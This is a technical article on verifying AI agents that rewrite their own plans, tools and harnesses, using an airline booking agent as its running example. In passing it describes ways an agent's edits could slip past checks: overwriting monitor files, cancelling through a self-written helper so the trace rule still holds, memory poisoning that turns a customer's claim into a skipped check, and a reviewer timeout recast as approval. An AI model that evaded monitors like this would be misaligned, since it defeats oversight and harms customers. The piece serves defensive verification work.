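# Verifying agents that rewrite their own plans and tool graphs at runtime

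## Agents that write and edit their own workflows

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Some agents now write part of that software themselves, creating the program that coordinates their work, adding tools, and changing both during a task. Verification, the branch of computer science that tries to establish that a program meets its requirements, was developed for programs that do not change between being checked and finishing their run. An agent that rewrites itself breaks that assumption, and it is not obvious what verification can still guarantee about it.

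### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file or send a message. It becomes an agent through a harness, the software around the model that turns its requests into actions, keeps state and enforces rules. Willison, in *How coding agents work*, describes a coding agent as a harness that extends the model with callable tools and with prompts the user never sees. A tool is a function that the model can request by name, such as one that reads a file or runs a command. The request, with its arguments, is a tool call. The harness executes the call and returns the result to the model as text.

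*How the agent loop works*, documentation from Claude's developer, Anthropic, follows a request to fix the failing tests in a login module. On the first turn, the model asks for the test suite to run, and three tests fail. On the second, it reads the module and its tests. On the third, it edits the module and runs the tests again, and they pass. On the fourth, it answers in words without calling a tool, which ends the loop. The model picked each step after seeing the previous result, with no sequence written beforehand, so a different error message would have led to different steps.

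A run's trace is the recorded sequence of its tool calls, arguments and results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Many of the requirements people want to place on an agent can be written as requirements on its traces, such as that no command touches the production database or that the tests always run before a commit.

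*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven functions of a harness, including assembling the text that the model reads, keeping memory between sessions, assigning work to sub-agents, and running the sandboxes, permissions and logs. The paper writes a run as $\tau \sim \mathrm{Run}(M, H, E)$, where the trace $\tau$ is a random outcome that depends on the model $M$, the harness $H$ and the environment $E$. Anyone who wants to constrain $\tau$ without retraining the model has to do so through $H$ or $E$. This is a problem if the agent can edit $H$, because $H$ also contains the permissions.

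### What an agent can rewrite

Here, an edit is any change the agent makes to its own plan, tool graph or harness. Repairing a user's program does not count. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) insist on separating changes to the product from changes to the agent that makes it. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart in coding agents, which can make both with the same file-editing tool.

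The smallest edit changes the next steps of a plan. A plan is the program, graph or list of steps that specifies which tool calls an agent will make, in what order and under what conditions. The agent in the login example had no written plan, but other agents write one first and revise it as results come in. An agent can also change course without editing its plan. In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rule to retry once if a search fails. If the rule was there from the start, following it leaves the plan's structure unchanged, whereas adding a new checking step after seeing the failure changes the structure.

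An agent may also write the program that coordinates several agents, which until recently was a developer's job. The program determines which agent starts, what instructions it gets and where its output goes.

An agent may also change its tool graph, which consists of the tools and sub-agents available to it and the links that specify which can follow or feed which. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes a software-repair agent that starts with only a command line and builds its own tools as it works. After each step, it is prompted to consider whether a new tool would help. The design is based on the premise that agents are software, so an agent can modify itself as it would any other code. Wei and colleagues report a spreadsheet case in which the coding agent Codex wrote itself tools for batch lookups and summaries. On the first task, tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but running time rose by 55%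 and token use by 16%; savings appeared from the second task on. Having fewer calls can also make traces harder to check, because each call does more inside code that the agent wrote, and a rule that checked the earlier, smaller steps may no longer have access to them.

Finally, an agent may rewrite the harness itself. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide the editable harness into four parts: context and state, control of the loop, the interface through which the agent acts, and verification and recovery. The harness is improved by repeatedly diagnosing failures from traces, proposing code patches, validating them and deploying those that pass. One system in their survey, the Darwin Gödel Machine, modifies its own code and keeps an archive of variants that did well on a benchmark. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) points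 out that such an archive is only as informative as the benchmark used to select its variants. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (2026) raises a more direct risk, that a faulty change can disable the process the system needs to recover.

### Dynamic workflows in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot

Commercial products also use agents that write their own workflows. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic released dynamic workflows in Claude Code, a feature it describes as Claude writing its own harness for the task at hand. *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* now lists the feature as generally available, with scripts that run tens to hundreds of sub-agents in parallel. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) presents the feature as a response to the weaknesses of a single agent that plans and executes a long job in one conversation. Such an agent tends to stop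 early, for instance after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It also favours its own findings when asked to judge them, and loses track of constraints as the harness condenses the conversation.

In a dynamic workflow, the user describes a task, Claude writes a JavaScript script for it, and a separate runtime executes the script in the background. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* distinguishes this from older arrangements by who holds the plan. Ordinarily, Claude decides turn by turn what to start next, and every result goes into its conversation. In a workflow, the script contains the loop and branches and stores the intermediate results, and Claude receives only the final answer. In the documentation's short sample script, one agent lists the files that handle web requests, and the script then starts an agent for each file to look for missing login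 checks and returns their findings.

The runtime allows a script up to 1,000 agents per run and, by default, up to 16 at a time. Only the agents can access files and the command line directly; the script cannot. Functions for the current time and random numbers fail inside the script so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls. To change a script, the user or Claude edits the file and relaunches it. The script is therefore new for each task but does not change while it runs. However, each agent it starts runs its own loop of model and tools, so a reader cannot tell from the script which commands the agents will run.

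A person can read the script before approving it, but Claude Code often doesn't ask for approval. In recent versions, terminal sessions start in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and Claude Code asks for consent only at the first workflow launch, although the agents' tool calls still go through permission checks. Anthropic contrasts these scripts with the static workflows developers used to write, which were generic because they had to cover every edge case. The new scripts are tailored to the task, but their weakness is that nobody has run them before.

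GitHub followed on 1 October with a public preview of dynamic workflows on all plans of Copilot, its coding assistant (*Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app*, 2026). The user can write the workflow or have Copilot write it, and the program is part of an extension to the product. Unlike Claude's scripts, a Copilot workflow can run commands and call other services directly, so a check of the program must cover those actions as well as the order in which agents start.

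In *Dynamic Workflows*, Sizikov (2026) used Copilot to turn a small customer-support process into code. The process translates a message, judges its mood, and passes it to one of three responding agents. It had previously existed only as written instructions that a coordinating agent was supposed to follow, so a reader couldn't be sure that the mood step would always come before the reply. The code makes that order explicit, which shows how moving a plan into code can make its properties possible to verify.

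### Why verification assumes a fixed program

Suppose an agent has written this plan for answering customers:

```
draft  = agent("Write a reply", message)
review = agent("Is this reply acceptable?", draft)
if review == "yes":
    send(draft)
```

No reply may go out unless the reviewer has answered yes. One way to check this requirement is to run the plan on 200 messages and inspect the traces. Even if all 200 comply, the models may behave differently on the next message, or on the same message in a later run.

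A proof is based on the text of the program, so it can cover every possible trace, not only those observed in tests. The instruction `send` occurs once, inside a branch that runs only when `review` equals "yes", so the requirement holds for every message and every answer that either model could give. Formally, the proof shows that for every input $x$, every trace of the program $P$ on $x$ satisfies the requirement $\varphi$.

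The proof shows only that the reviewer approved the replies, not that they are good. It assumes that the runtime executes an `if` correctly and that the drafting agent has no other way to send mail.

Now suppose the reviewer keeps timing out, and the agent edits the condition so that a missing answer also counts as approval. Call the new program $P'$. The old proof is still valid for $P$, but it does not cover the traces of $P'$, however small the edit. To keep the guarantee, someone must either prove the requirement again for $P'$ or show a connection between the two programs, for example that $P'$ can produce only traces that $P$ could already produce. Test results for $P$ do not automatically carry over either, though people are more inclined to assume that they do.

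How hard a plan is to verify depends on when its structure is fixed. Yue and colleagues classify systems by how much that structure can vary once the system is in use. In some systems it can't vary at all, while others switch parts of a fixed graph on and off, so developers can still check the whole graph in advance. Others generate a graph before each run, as dynamic workflows do, so the check has to happen after the graph is generated and before it runs. Systems that edit the graph during the run are the hardest to verify, because no complete plan exists until the run is over. One option is to give up edits altogether. Yue and colleagues regard static designs as particularly compatible with verification, since developers can check them before deployment, but these designs become brittle when tools or tasks change.

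### Self-modifying code, dynamic loading and reflection

Programs that change were a problem long before language models, and the oldest form is self-modifying code. Most computers keep instructions in the same kind of memory as data, so a running program can overwrite its own instructions. Programmers on some early machines did this routinely. To step through a list of numbers, for example, a loop would add one to the address inside its own load instruction. Modern examples include just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code while a program runs and may patch it later, and malware that unpacks itself to evade scanners. The program listing describes the code only as it is when execution starts. The program can change the code after that, so logics for self-modifying code treat it as part of the program's state.

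Dynamic loading adds code to a program after it has started, and can leave the existing instructions unchanged. A photo editor loads a plug-in, a browser downloads and runs a page's scripts, and Java loads a class when the program first needs it. Anyone reasoning about the program at the start has to make assumptions about components they haven't seen, and someone has to check those assumptions when the components load. Agents load dynamically when they pick up tools partway through a run, and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents includes a search tool that finds and loads other tools on demand. Claude Code's workflow scripts can't load code dynamically, because a script that contains JavaScript's `import()` call fails before the run starts.

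Reflection is a program's ability to treat its own structure as data. A Java program can list the methods of a class and call one whose name it has just read from a file. A Python program can replace a method on an object already in use. Even when a program only inspects itself, some of its calls depend on strings that don't exist until it runs, so static analysis, which examines code without running it, has to estimate what those strings might be. An agent that improves its own harness both inspects and changes itself, by reading its source and its traces and then patching the source.

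Agents differ from these older cases in what writes the new code. A compiler generates instructions by rules that its developers wrote and can study, whereas a language model writes an agent's edits in response to whatever text it has just read, which may include a web page or a stranger's bug report.

### Temporary and lasting edits

Edits also differ in how long they last. Temporary edits apply to one run, while lasting edits carry over to later runs. The tools that *Live-SWE-agent* describes are temporary edits because, as Zhou and colleagues observe, they mainly serve later steps of the same repair. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes lasting edits by design, because each new variant starts from an archived one.

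In the commercial products, the boundary is easy to cross. Claude Code stores each run's script with the session that produced it. A user can save the script as a command with one key press, either privately or in a project folder that everyone who copies the project receives. Sizikov reports that Copilot by default keeps a new workflow for the current session, and that colleagues can use it once somebody moves it into the shared repository. Memory crosses the boundary even more easily, because Claude Code saves notes for itself as it works and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, at the start of every session.

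Wei and colleagues express lasting changes to a harness as $H_k = \mathrm{Update}(H_{k-1}, B_k)$, where $B_k$ is a batch of runs from the previous harness. If no revision passes the admission step, $H_k$ is $H_{k-1}$. Accumulating logs or condensing a conversation under fixed rules does not count as a revision. The formula also shows how one bad revision can lead to another, because each revision affects the runs used to make the next.

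A temporary edit stops influencing the agent's behaviour when the run ends, but it can still do permanent harm. A message stays sent, and Claude Code's checkpoints, which restore earlier versions of files, cannot undo actions on remote databases or deployments. A check on a temporary edit needs evidence that the edit is acceptable for the current task, while a check on a lasting edit needs evidence that it is acceptable for tasks nobody has posed yet. Zhou and colleagues warn that success on the current task cannot establish this, since a correct repair may leave behind an overgeneralized lesson.

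In Claude Code's manual mode, the approval prompt includes an option to turn off future prompts for a workflow that the user has saved, but not for a script that Claude has just written for the current task. The user's consent applies to the workflow's name in a project, and Claude will edit the script behind that name on request. Lasting edits can therefore get less review than one-off scripts, although one might expect them to get more.

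## Listing what the agent can change and what must stay true

To check an edit, a developer first has to know which parts of the agent an edit can change and which requirements must still hold afterward. Each of these requirements is an invariant, a property that holds at the start and after every permitted step or edit.

An airline's booking agent, for example, can look up a reservation, check whether the passenger has already flown any of its flights, cancel the reservation, refund money, read a customer's file and send email. It writes a new plan for each request and sometimes writes small helper tools for itself. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for checking agents' plans on a similar airline desk, and two of the requirements below come from that paper's rules.

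### What the agent can change

An inventory for the booking agent might look like this. The entries in the third column are choices that the airline has to make.

| Item | Example | Who may write it | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The cancellation policy in plain language | Developers; the agent writes prompts for its sub-agents | Until the next release; one run for sub-agents |
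| Plan | Look up, check, cancel, refund | The agent | One run, unless someone saves the plan |
| Tool definitions | The name, description, arguments and code of the cancel tool | Developers; the agent writes helper tools | Until the next release; one run for helper tools |
| Routing | Which sub-agent handles refunds | The agent, from a list that developers set | One run |
| Memory | A note that a customer prefers aisle seats | The agent | Until someone deletes the note and everything derived from it |
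| Permissions | The refund limit; the addresses that may receive customer data | The airline's managers | Until a manager revokes them |
| Monitors (components that see each action before it happens and can block it) | The code that stops a forbidden cancellation | Security staff | Until the next reviewed release |

The third column has to record who actually has access, whatever the developers intended. If a helper tool runs with the same rights as the harness, the agent can overwrite the monitor's files, and "security staff" is the wrong entry for the monitor. Tool descriptions are also easy to overlook, but the model uses them to choose tools, so changing a description can alter the agent's behaviour even if the tool's code stays the same.

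More people can influence the agent's memory than the table suggests, because the agent writes its notes from text that other people supplied. A customer might write that their bookings are exempt from the flown check, and the agent's summary may keep the exemption but omit that it was only the customer's claim. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe several attacks in which outside text enters an agent's memory and later returns as apparently helpful context. They argue that permission to store something should be separate from permission to act on it. In a memory note, the exemption only describes the customer, but if the agent copies it into a saved plan, it becomes a branch that skips the check. The survey compares stored items by persistence, observability, authority, scope and reversibility. An airline could add columns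 to the table for what each item can influence and how to undo a change to it.

An approval can also stay in force after the plan that a manager reviewed has changed, as can happen with saved workflows in Claude Code. Chen and colleagues report a proposal that every approval specify which changes leave it valid and set a fixed limit on what it can ever authorize. In the inventory, the airline could note beside each permission which edits cancel it.

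### Four requirements for the booking agent

In the notation of He and colleagues, a trace of $k$ tool calls is $\sigma = \langle (a_1, x_1, r_1), \ldots, (a_k, x_k, r_k) \rangle$, where $a_i$ is a tool, $x_i$ its arguments and $r_i$ its result. The symbol $\prec$ means "comes before", and rid is the reservation number. The airline has four rules.

- The flown-check rule: the agent cancels a reservation only after a successful flown check on the same reservation, meaning one that found no flight already flown.

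$$\forall c{:}\text{cancel}.\ \exists f{:}\text{flown}.\ f \prec c \,\wedge\, f.\text{rid} = c.\text{rid} \,\wedge\, f.\text{result} = \text{none}$$

- The privacy rule: no customer data goes to outside addresses. Here $A$ is the set of approved addresses, and $\leadsto$ means that the value on the right depends on the data on the left.

$$\forall d{:}\text{readfile}.\ \forall e{:}\text{email}.\ (d.\text{result} \leadsto e.\text{content}) \Rightarrow e.\text{to} \in A$$

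- The read-back rule: after every write, the agent later looks up the reservation it changed.

$$\forall w{:}\text{write}.\ \exists l{:}\text{lookup}.\ w \prec l \,\wedge\, l.\text{rid} = w.\text{rid}$$

- The budget rule: a run makes at most $N$ model calls.

$$\text{modelcalls}(\sigma) \leq N$$

Writing even these short formulas involves decisions. A write here means a cancellation or a refund, but not an email, because the agent has no tool for reading sent mail. If $A$ contains only the airline's own addresses, the agent can't send customers their own data. The flown-check formula sets no time limit, so an agent that checks on Monday and cancels on Thursday complies even if the passenger flew on Wednesday. The read-back formula requires a lookup but doesn't require comparing the result with the intended change.

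The first three rules also name tools, which the agent can change. If it writes a helper that cancels reservations by contacting the airline's server directly, the trace contains no call to the cancel tool and the flown-check formula still holds. The airline can close this gap by defining a cancellation as any call that changes a reservation's status to cancelled. Changes to a tool's arguments matter too. In the main example of He and colleagues, the flown check takes a reservation number, but in their airline benchmark it takes a list of flights, so the formula needs a lookup to connect those flights to the reservation. An agent that switched from one version to the other would break the rule's formula without editing it.

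### Which requirements one trace can settle

The flown-check rule is a safety property, which means that once a trace breaks it, nothing later in the run can repair the violation. Formally, a set of traces $S$ is a safety property if every trace outside $S$ has a finite beginning that no trace in $S$ shares. For the flown-check rule, that beginning ends at the first unchecked cancellation. One trace is enough to decide whether the agent complied on that run, but not whether its plan would comply on every run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any formula about a plan's trace in temporal logic, a family of logics for describing order in time. That definition would include the read-back rule.

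The read-back rule is a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happens. Formally, $L$ is a liveness property if every finite trace can be continued into a trace in $L$. While the run continues, the agent can still perform the missing lookup, so a trace can't prove a violation until the run ends. He and colleagues therefore check such rules when the task finishes, which may be too late to help. A monitor can block an unchecked cancellation, but it can't make a model read something back. Adding a deadline, such as a lookup within three tool calls of the write, turns the rule into a safety property.

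The budget rule is a resource property because it limits what the agent consumes. A fixed cap is also a safety property, and one trace is enough to check it if the harness records model calls as well as tool calls, including those made by sub-agents. But if the airline wants an average of no more than 20 model calls per request, a single run with 60 calls can't show whether the agent meets the requirement. The budget rule can also conflict with the read-back rule. If the agent uses its last permitted model call on a cancellation, it has none left to request the lookup. The harness could hold one call in reserve or perform the lookup itself.

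The privacy rule is an information-flow property, and it is the hardest of the four to judge. Suppose the agent reads a file that shows an unpaid debt, then emails an outside travel agency that it cannot help with the booking. The email contains no text from the file, but it still reveals something about the debt if the agent would have agreed to help a customer without one. Because a single trace cannot show this, someone has to compare the run with one in which the file was different. The strict form of the rule, noninterference, requires that if two runs start out differing only in the customer files, outside addresses receive the same messages in both. Since a language model's choices are partly random, the comparison must either hold the random choices fixed or compare the probabilities of the messages.

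The $\leadsto$ in the formula above is an approximation that can be checked on one trace. He and colleagues record, for each variable in a plan, which tools' results contributed to its current value. This covers copied data and anything computed from it, but not a plan that branches on the debt and sends a fixed sentence in each branch, because the sentence contains nothing from the file. A cruder rule would cover that case by forbidding all email to outside addresses once the agent has read any customer file. This rule is a safety property, so it can be checked on one trace, but it blocks many harmless messages. Even this rule fails if the agent saves customer data in memory, because the next run can email the data without opening a file. The airline would have to keep such data out of memory or treat reading a note as reading a file.

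### Rice's theorem and checkers that sometimes refuse

Judging a finished trace is easier than judging a plan, because a plan may produce infinitely many traces. Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property that depends on a program's behavior rather than its text, and that some programs have and others lack. It proves that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program has such a property.

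The flown-check rule shows why. For any program $Q$ that makes no tool calls, we can write a plan that runs $Q$ and then cancels a reservation without a flown check. The plan reaches the cancellation, and so breaks the rule, exactly when $Q$ finishes. We could therefore use a perfect checker for the rule to determine whether any such program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. The theorem applies to plans in JavaScript, including Claude Code's workflow scripts.

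A checker can guarantee that every plan it accepts complies if it is allowed to reject some compliant plans. For example, it could accept a plan only if every path through the plan's text to a cancellation first checks whether that reservation has been flown and tests the result. It would then reject a compliant plan that has an unchecked cancellation in a branch that can never run. Java compilers have long rejected programs in which some path through the text reads a variable before giving it a value, even if that path can never run. An agent can respond to a rejection by rewriting its plan in a form the checker accepts, so a false rejection often adds only a few model calls.

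The other way to get around the theorem is to restrict the language. A plan without loops has a finite number of paths, and a checker can examine each of them. The argument with $Q$ then fails because a plan can no longer contain an arbitrary program. He et al. have the agent write plans in a small purpose-built language, and they reject any plan that contains a cycle. The agent therefore cannot write a plan that searches until it finds a seat; it has to set a maximum number of attempts. Some plans still get no answer, because the conditions along a path can be too hard for an automatic prover to settle in the time allowed.

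### How specifications go wrong

Even a checker that works perfectly can report no violations in an unsafe plan if the formula it checks is wrong. Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies, call this false assurance and consider specification the field's bottleneck. Their main evidence is that only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations into a planning language described the intended problem.

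*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard language for stating a problem's actions, starting state and goal. It judged each translation by converting it and the correct answer into graphs, adding any goal conditions that were only implied, and checking whether the graphs matched. GPT-4o, without additional training, got 24.8 percent right, and the best model trained on the task, Gemma 2 27B, got 34.2 percent. Yet 94.4 percent of GPT-4o's translations were solvable problems, so running a planner on them would have exposed few of the errors.

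This is weak evidence about safety rules for today's agents. The test used models from 2024 in three toy settings, where robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms and paint tiles, and it included no safety rules. Many of the errors came from models adding object types that the setting did not use, and scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored those errors. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026), six models from 2025 handled 92 to 96 percent of 90 goals correctly. Their task was easier because they translated only the goal, not the starting state. For half of the goals, the right answer was that PDDL could not express them in the given setting, but each model still wrote a formal goal for two to four of those 45. The same error with an airline's rules would produce a formula for a rule the airline never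 had.

Newer models still do poorly when they have to write a specification for a program that may contain bugs. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a requirement in plain language and a C program, without revealing whether the program was correct. For 903 faulty programs, a faithful specification should have made verification fail, but each model produced a specification judged faithful for only 24 to 26 percent of them. The true rate may be higher, because the experiment turned off the models' extended reasoning and the tests could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications. Less often, the faulty program passed verification. Some of the specifications in those cases were too weak to expose the bug, but more had copied it, including 27 of GPT-5.5's 33.

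Copying is a particular danger when an agent writes both its plan and the plan's specification. If the plan treats a timeout of the flown check as clearance to cancel, a specification drawn from the plan may permit cancellation after a timeout, and the plan will pass. Feedback from the verifier does not reliably help. When Wang and colleagues let models revise their specifications using this feedback, the number of faithful specifications for the faulty programs rose for two models but fell from 256 to 251 for GPT-5.5. It is safer to write the formulas from the airline's policy before the agent writes any plan.

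A specification can also be too strict. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used language models to translate an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar, a language for access rules. The translation covered more than the 23 rules that earlier researchers had coded by hand. On recorded runs of ordinary tasks, the generated rules blocked 94 to 100 percent of the runs that tried to change a record. The experiment did not measure whether the agent could still do its job, so it is unclear how many of those blocks were justified. Cedar also evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones, so it is poorly suited to rules about order, such as the flown-check rule, unless the harness supplies the history.

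Writing good specifications takes people's time, though perhaps less than one would expect. He et al. used 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for an online shop and 41 for a mixed set of file, database and office tasks. Each set took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking formulas that a language model had drafted. They went through each policy clause by clause to confirm that every enforceable rule about changing data had at least one formula. They still found formulas that misstated the policy and rules that had no formula when they audited their experimental results, and corrected both.

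At least one formula in the published list is still too loose. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula for the amount accepts either figure, and a separate formula requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent that pays $100 per passenger for a delay violates neither formula. The clause-by-clause review would miss this because the clause does have a formula. Testing the formulas on a made-up trace with a delayed flight and a $100 payment per passenger would reveal the error.

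## Proving that a property survives every edit

Once the airline has written down its requirements, it can use mathematical induction to prove beforehand that none of the booking agent's edits can break them, provided that someone has specified which edits the agent may make. The airline would prefer this to verifying the whole agent again after each edit, because the agent may make dozens of edits in one task.

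### Induction over edits

In the agent's tool graph, let a link from one tool to another mean that the first tool's output may feed the second. Call the tool that reads customer files A and the tool that sends email to outside addresses C. A version of the privacy rule then says that no path leads from A to C. Write $I(G)$ for "the graph $G$ has no path from A to C", $G_0$ for the starting graph and $E$ for the set of permitted edits. The proof has two parts:

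$$I(G_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall e \in E.\ \forall G.\ I(G) \Rightarrow I(e(G))$$

If the starting graph is safe and every permitted edit turns a safe graph into another safe graph, then the graph is safe after any sequence of permitted edits. A property that every permitted edit preserves is called an inductive invariant.

Induction avoids having to check every possible graph. If the agent can add any of 20 optional links, there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible graphs, but induction needs only 20 proof obligations, one for each edit. A twenty-first link doubles the number of graphs but adds only one obligation. If the agent can also create new tools, the number of graphs is infinite, while the number of kinds of edit stays small. Each obligation is harder to prove than a single graph is to check, though, because it must hold for every safe graph.

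With no restriction on the edits, the proof fails immediately, since a link straight from A to C breaks the rule. The edit needs a condition, or guard: the agent may add a link from $u$ to $v$ only if the current graph has no path from A to $u$ or no path from $v$ to C. (A tool counts as having a path to itself.)

To see that the guard is enough, suppose that a safe graph gains a link from $u$ to $v$ and now has a path from A to C. The path must use the new link. The part before its first use of the link is an old path from A to $u$, and the part after its last use is an old path from $v$ to C. The guard would have rejected the link if both old paths existed, so there can be no path from A to C. The same argument covers all 20 links and any others the agent proposes later. Removing a link can't create a path, so removals need no guard. The guard also never rejects a safe link, because if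 both old paths exist, the new link joins them into a forbidden path.

### Two edits that are safe apart

Suppose that A, C and a summarizing tool B start with no links between them. Edit $e_1$ adds a link from A to B, and edit $e_2$ adds one from B to C. Tested on the original graph, each is harmless. Together they let the agent read a customer's file, summarize it and email the summary to a stranger:

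$$I(e_1(G_0)) \text{ and } I(e_2(G_0)) \text{ are true, but } I(e_2(e_1(G_0))) \text{ is false.}$$

The two tests covered only the original graph. The inductive proof requires $e_2$ to be safe on every safe graph, but $e_2$ is unsafe on the safe graph that already has a link from A to B. The harness therefore has to check edits one at a time, each against the graph produced by the edits accepted so far.

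The graph that a check reads must also stay current until the edit takes effect. If two sub-agents propose $e_1$ and $e_2$ at the same time, both checks can read the graph without links and approve. To prevent this, the harness must run the check and the edit as a single step that nothing can interrupt.

Chang and Geng (2026) built *Mnemosyne*, a runtime that treats every change a language model generates as a proposal and uses a fixed gate to check it against the current state. In one test, 80 simultaneous proposals competed for a shared capacity. Versions that did not process proposals serially, or that used a weak lock, accepted invalid ones and allocated more capacity than there was. Mnemosyne accepted only the 32 valid proposals. Chang and Geng deliberately made the comparison systems permissive, so the test can't show how often the problem would occur in ordinary software. The gate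 reduced throughput by 5.2 to 6.6 percent compared with writing to the same database without it.

Mnemosyne's proof that simultaneous proposals behave as if they arrived one by one holds only if their declared scopes cover every possible conflict. Each proposal declares a scope, such as a customer or a resource, and the gate serializes or rejects proposals whose scopes conflict. Full coverage is hard to guarantee for a rule about paths. Suppose the graph already has a link from B to a fourth tool, D. One edit adds a link from A to B, and another adds a link from D to C. The edits have no tool in common, yet together they complete a path from A to C, so the only safe scope for this rule is the entire graph.

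Sometimes an agent needs to make two changes together, such as removing the link from A to B and adding one from B to C. The harness can treat the pair as one edit and check the final graph. But B may still hold customer data that it received through the old link, and it can leak that data to C through the new one, even though neither the old graph nor the new graph has a path from A to C. The invariant must therefore cover the data the tools hold as well as how they are connected.

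### Working backward from forbidden patterns

The proof for adding a link took a few lines, but an agent with many kinds of edit would need many such proofs. *Symbolic Invariant Verification for Systems with Dynamic Structural Adaptation* (Becker, Beyer and colleagues, 2006) automated them for a system of driverless rail shuttles that form and leave convoys. The model represents the shuttles and track segments as a graph. Each rule for changing the graph has a left side, the pattern that must be present, and a right side, the pattern that replaces it. Forbidden patterns describe dangers, such as two shuttles on the same segment.

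The checker takes one rule and one forbidden pattern at a time. A rule can cause a violation only in the part of the graph it touches, so the checker lists every way the rule's right side can overlap the forbidden pattern. There are finitely many overlaps, even when infinitely many graphs are reachable. For each overlap, the checker applies the rule backward to find what the graph looked like just before. It discards the case if that earlier graph already contained a forbidden pattern, because induction considers only safe starting graphs, or if a rule with higher priority would have applied instead. Any remaining case gives a safe graph that the rule makes unsafe, which the checker reports as a counterexample.

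When Becker and colleagues checked only the rules for physical movement, the tool found the collisions they expected. The model passed when they included the rules for coordinating the shuttles, but they first had to add the condition that no shuttle heads for an occupied segment without coordinating with the shuttle on it, which the design already implied. The induction covers every graph that satisfies the stated invariant, including graphs the system could never reach, and some of those lead to a collision in one step. A requirement can therefore hold in every reachable graph and still fail the proof until someone finds and adds the facts that rule out the unreachable ones.

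The whole check took 34 minutes on a computer that was already old in 2006, or 5 minutes with a more compact encoding of the patterns. For comparison, Becker and colleagues enumerated the reachable graphs for a layout with 15 track segments, which took 2 minutes with three shuttles, 7 with four and 55 with five, and was intractable with more. The enumeration covered only one layout and starting position, whereas the inductive result holds for any start that satisfies the invariant. When a pattern requires something to be absent, the inductive method may report a counterexample that matches no actual graph.

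A forbidden pattern can't express the privacy rule directly, because the pattern has a fixed size and a path from A to C can be any length. The airline can solve this by labeling each tool "restricted" if it may hold customer data and "open" if it may not. A is restricted, C is open, and the only forbidden pattern is a link from a restricted tool to an open one. Every tool on a path from A must then be restricted, so no path can reach C.

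The harness now checks a new link by reading two labels instead of searching the graph. In the earlier example, it refuses the link from B to C if B is restricted, and the link from A to B if B is open. Neither decision depends on the other edit, so the harness can check both at the same time as long as the labels stay fixed. B also stays restricted after the agent removes its link from A, so any data left in B still can't reach the outside email tool. The drawbacks are that someone has to choose B's label in advance, and that a restricted B can never feed the email tool, even if it has never received any customer data.

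### Code as data in a logic

The agent can also rewrite the code inside a tool, and a graph of links does not show that change. Proofs about code often use Hoare logic. Its basic statement, $\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}$, means that if $P$ is true before the program $C$ runs, $Q$ is true when it finishes. Older versions of the logic assume that $C$ never changes. Touili and Ye (2019), in *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code*, describe a logic by Cai and colleagues that drops this assumption and treats the program's code like any other data structure in memory. Cai and colleagues used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof, to certify a series of self-modifying programs that run on ordinary processors.

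Touili and Ye give an example, for another purpose, that shows why this matters. The bytes `ff 09` at address 2 mean "push 9", which puts the number 9 on the program's stack. Another instruction overwrites the first byte with `0c`, so the two bytes now mean "jump to address 9", where the program copies a file. Someone who read only the original listing would conclude that the program never copies the file.

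Jensen, Benton and Kennedy (2013), in *High-Level Separation Logic for Low-Level Code*, write $i..j \mapsto \iota$ when the bytes from address $i$ up to, but not including, $j$ decode to the instruction $\iota$. Slightly simplified, the effect of the overwriting is

$$\{2..4 \mapsto \text{push } 9\}\quad \text{write 0c to address 2}\quad \{2..4 \mapsto \text{jump } 9\}$$

The instruction that will run later appears in the conditions before and after the write, just as a variable would. A full version would also include the write instruction, since it is stored in memory too.

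Describing the whole of memory at every step would make proofs unbearably long. Separation logic avoids this with the frame rule:

$$\frac{\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}}{\{P * R\}\ C\ \{Q * R\}}$$

The symbol $*$ means that the two descriptions concern separate parts of memory. If $C$ works correctly using only the part that $P$ describes, then any true description $R$ of the rest remains true. In the booking agent, a proof that a rewrite changes only the summarizing tool's code also proves that the refund tool's code is unchanged, so nobody has to examine the refund tool.

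If an agent's refund tool calls its summarizing tool, a change to the summarizing tool may change how the refund tool behaves. A proof about refunds then has to rely on the summarizing tool's contract, which specifies the conditions its inputs and outputs must meet. Whoever changes the summarizing tool must show that the new version still satisfies the contract.

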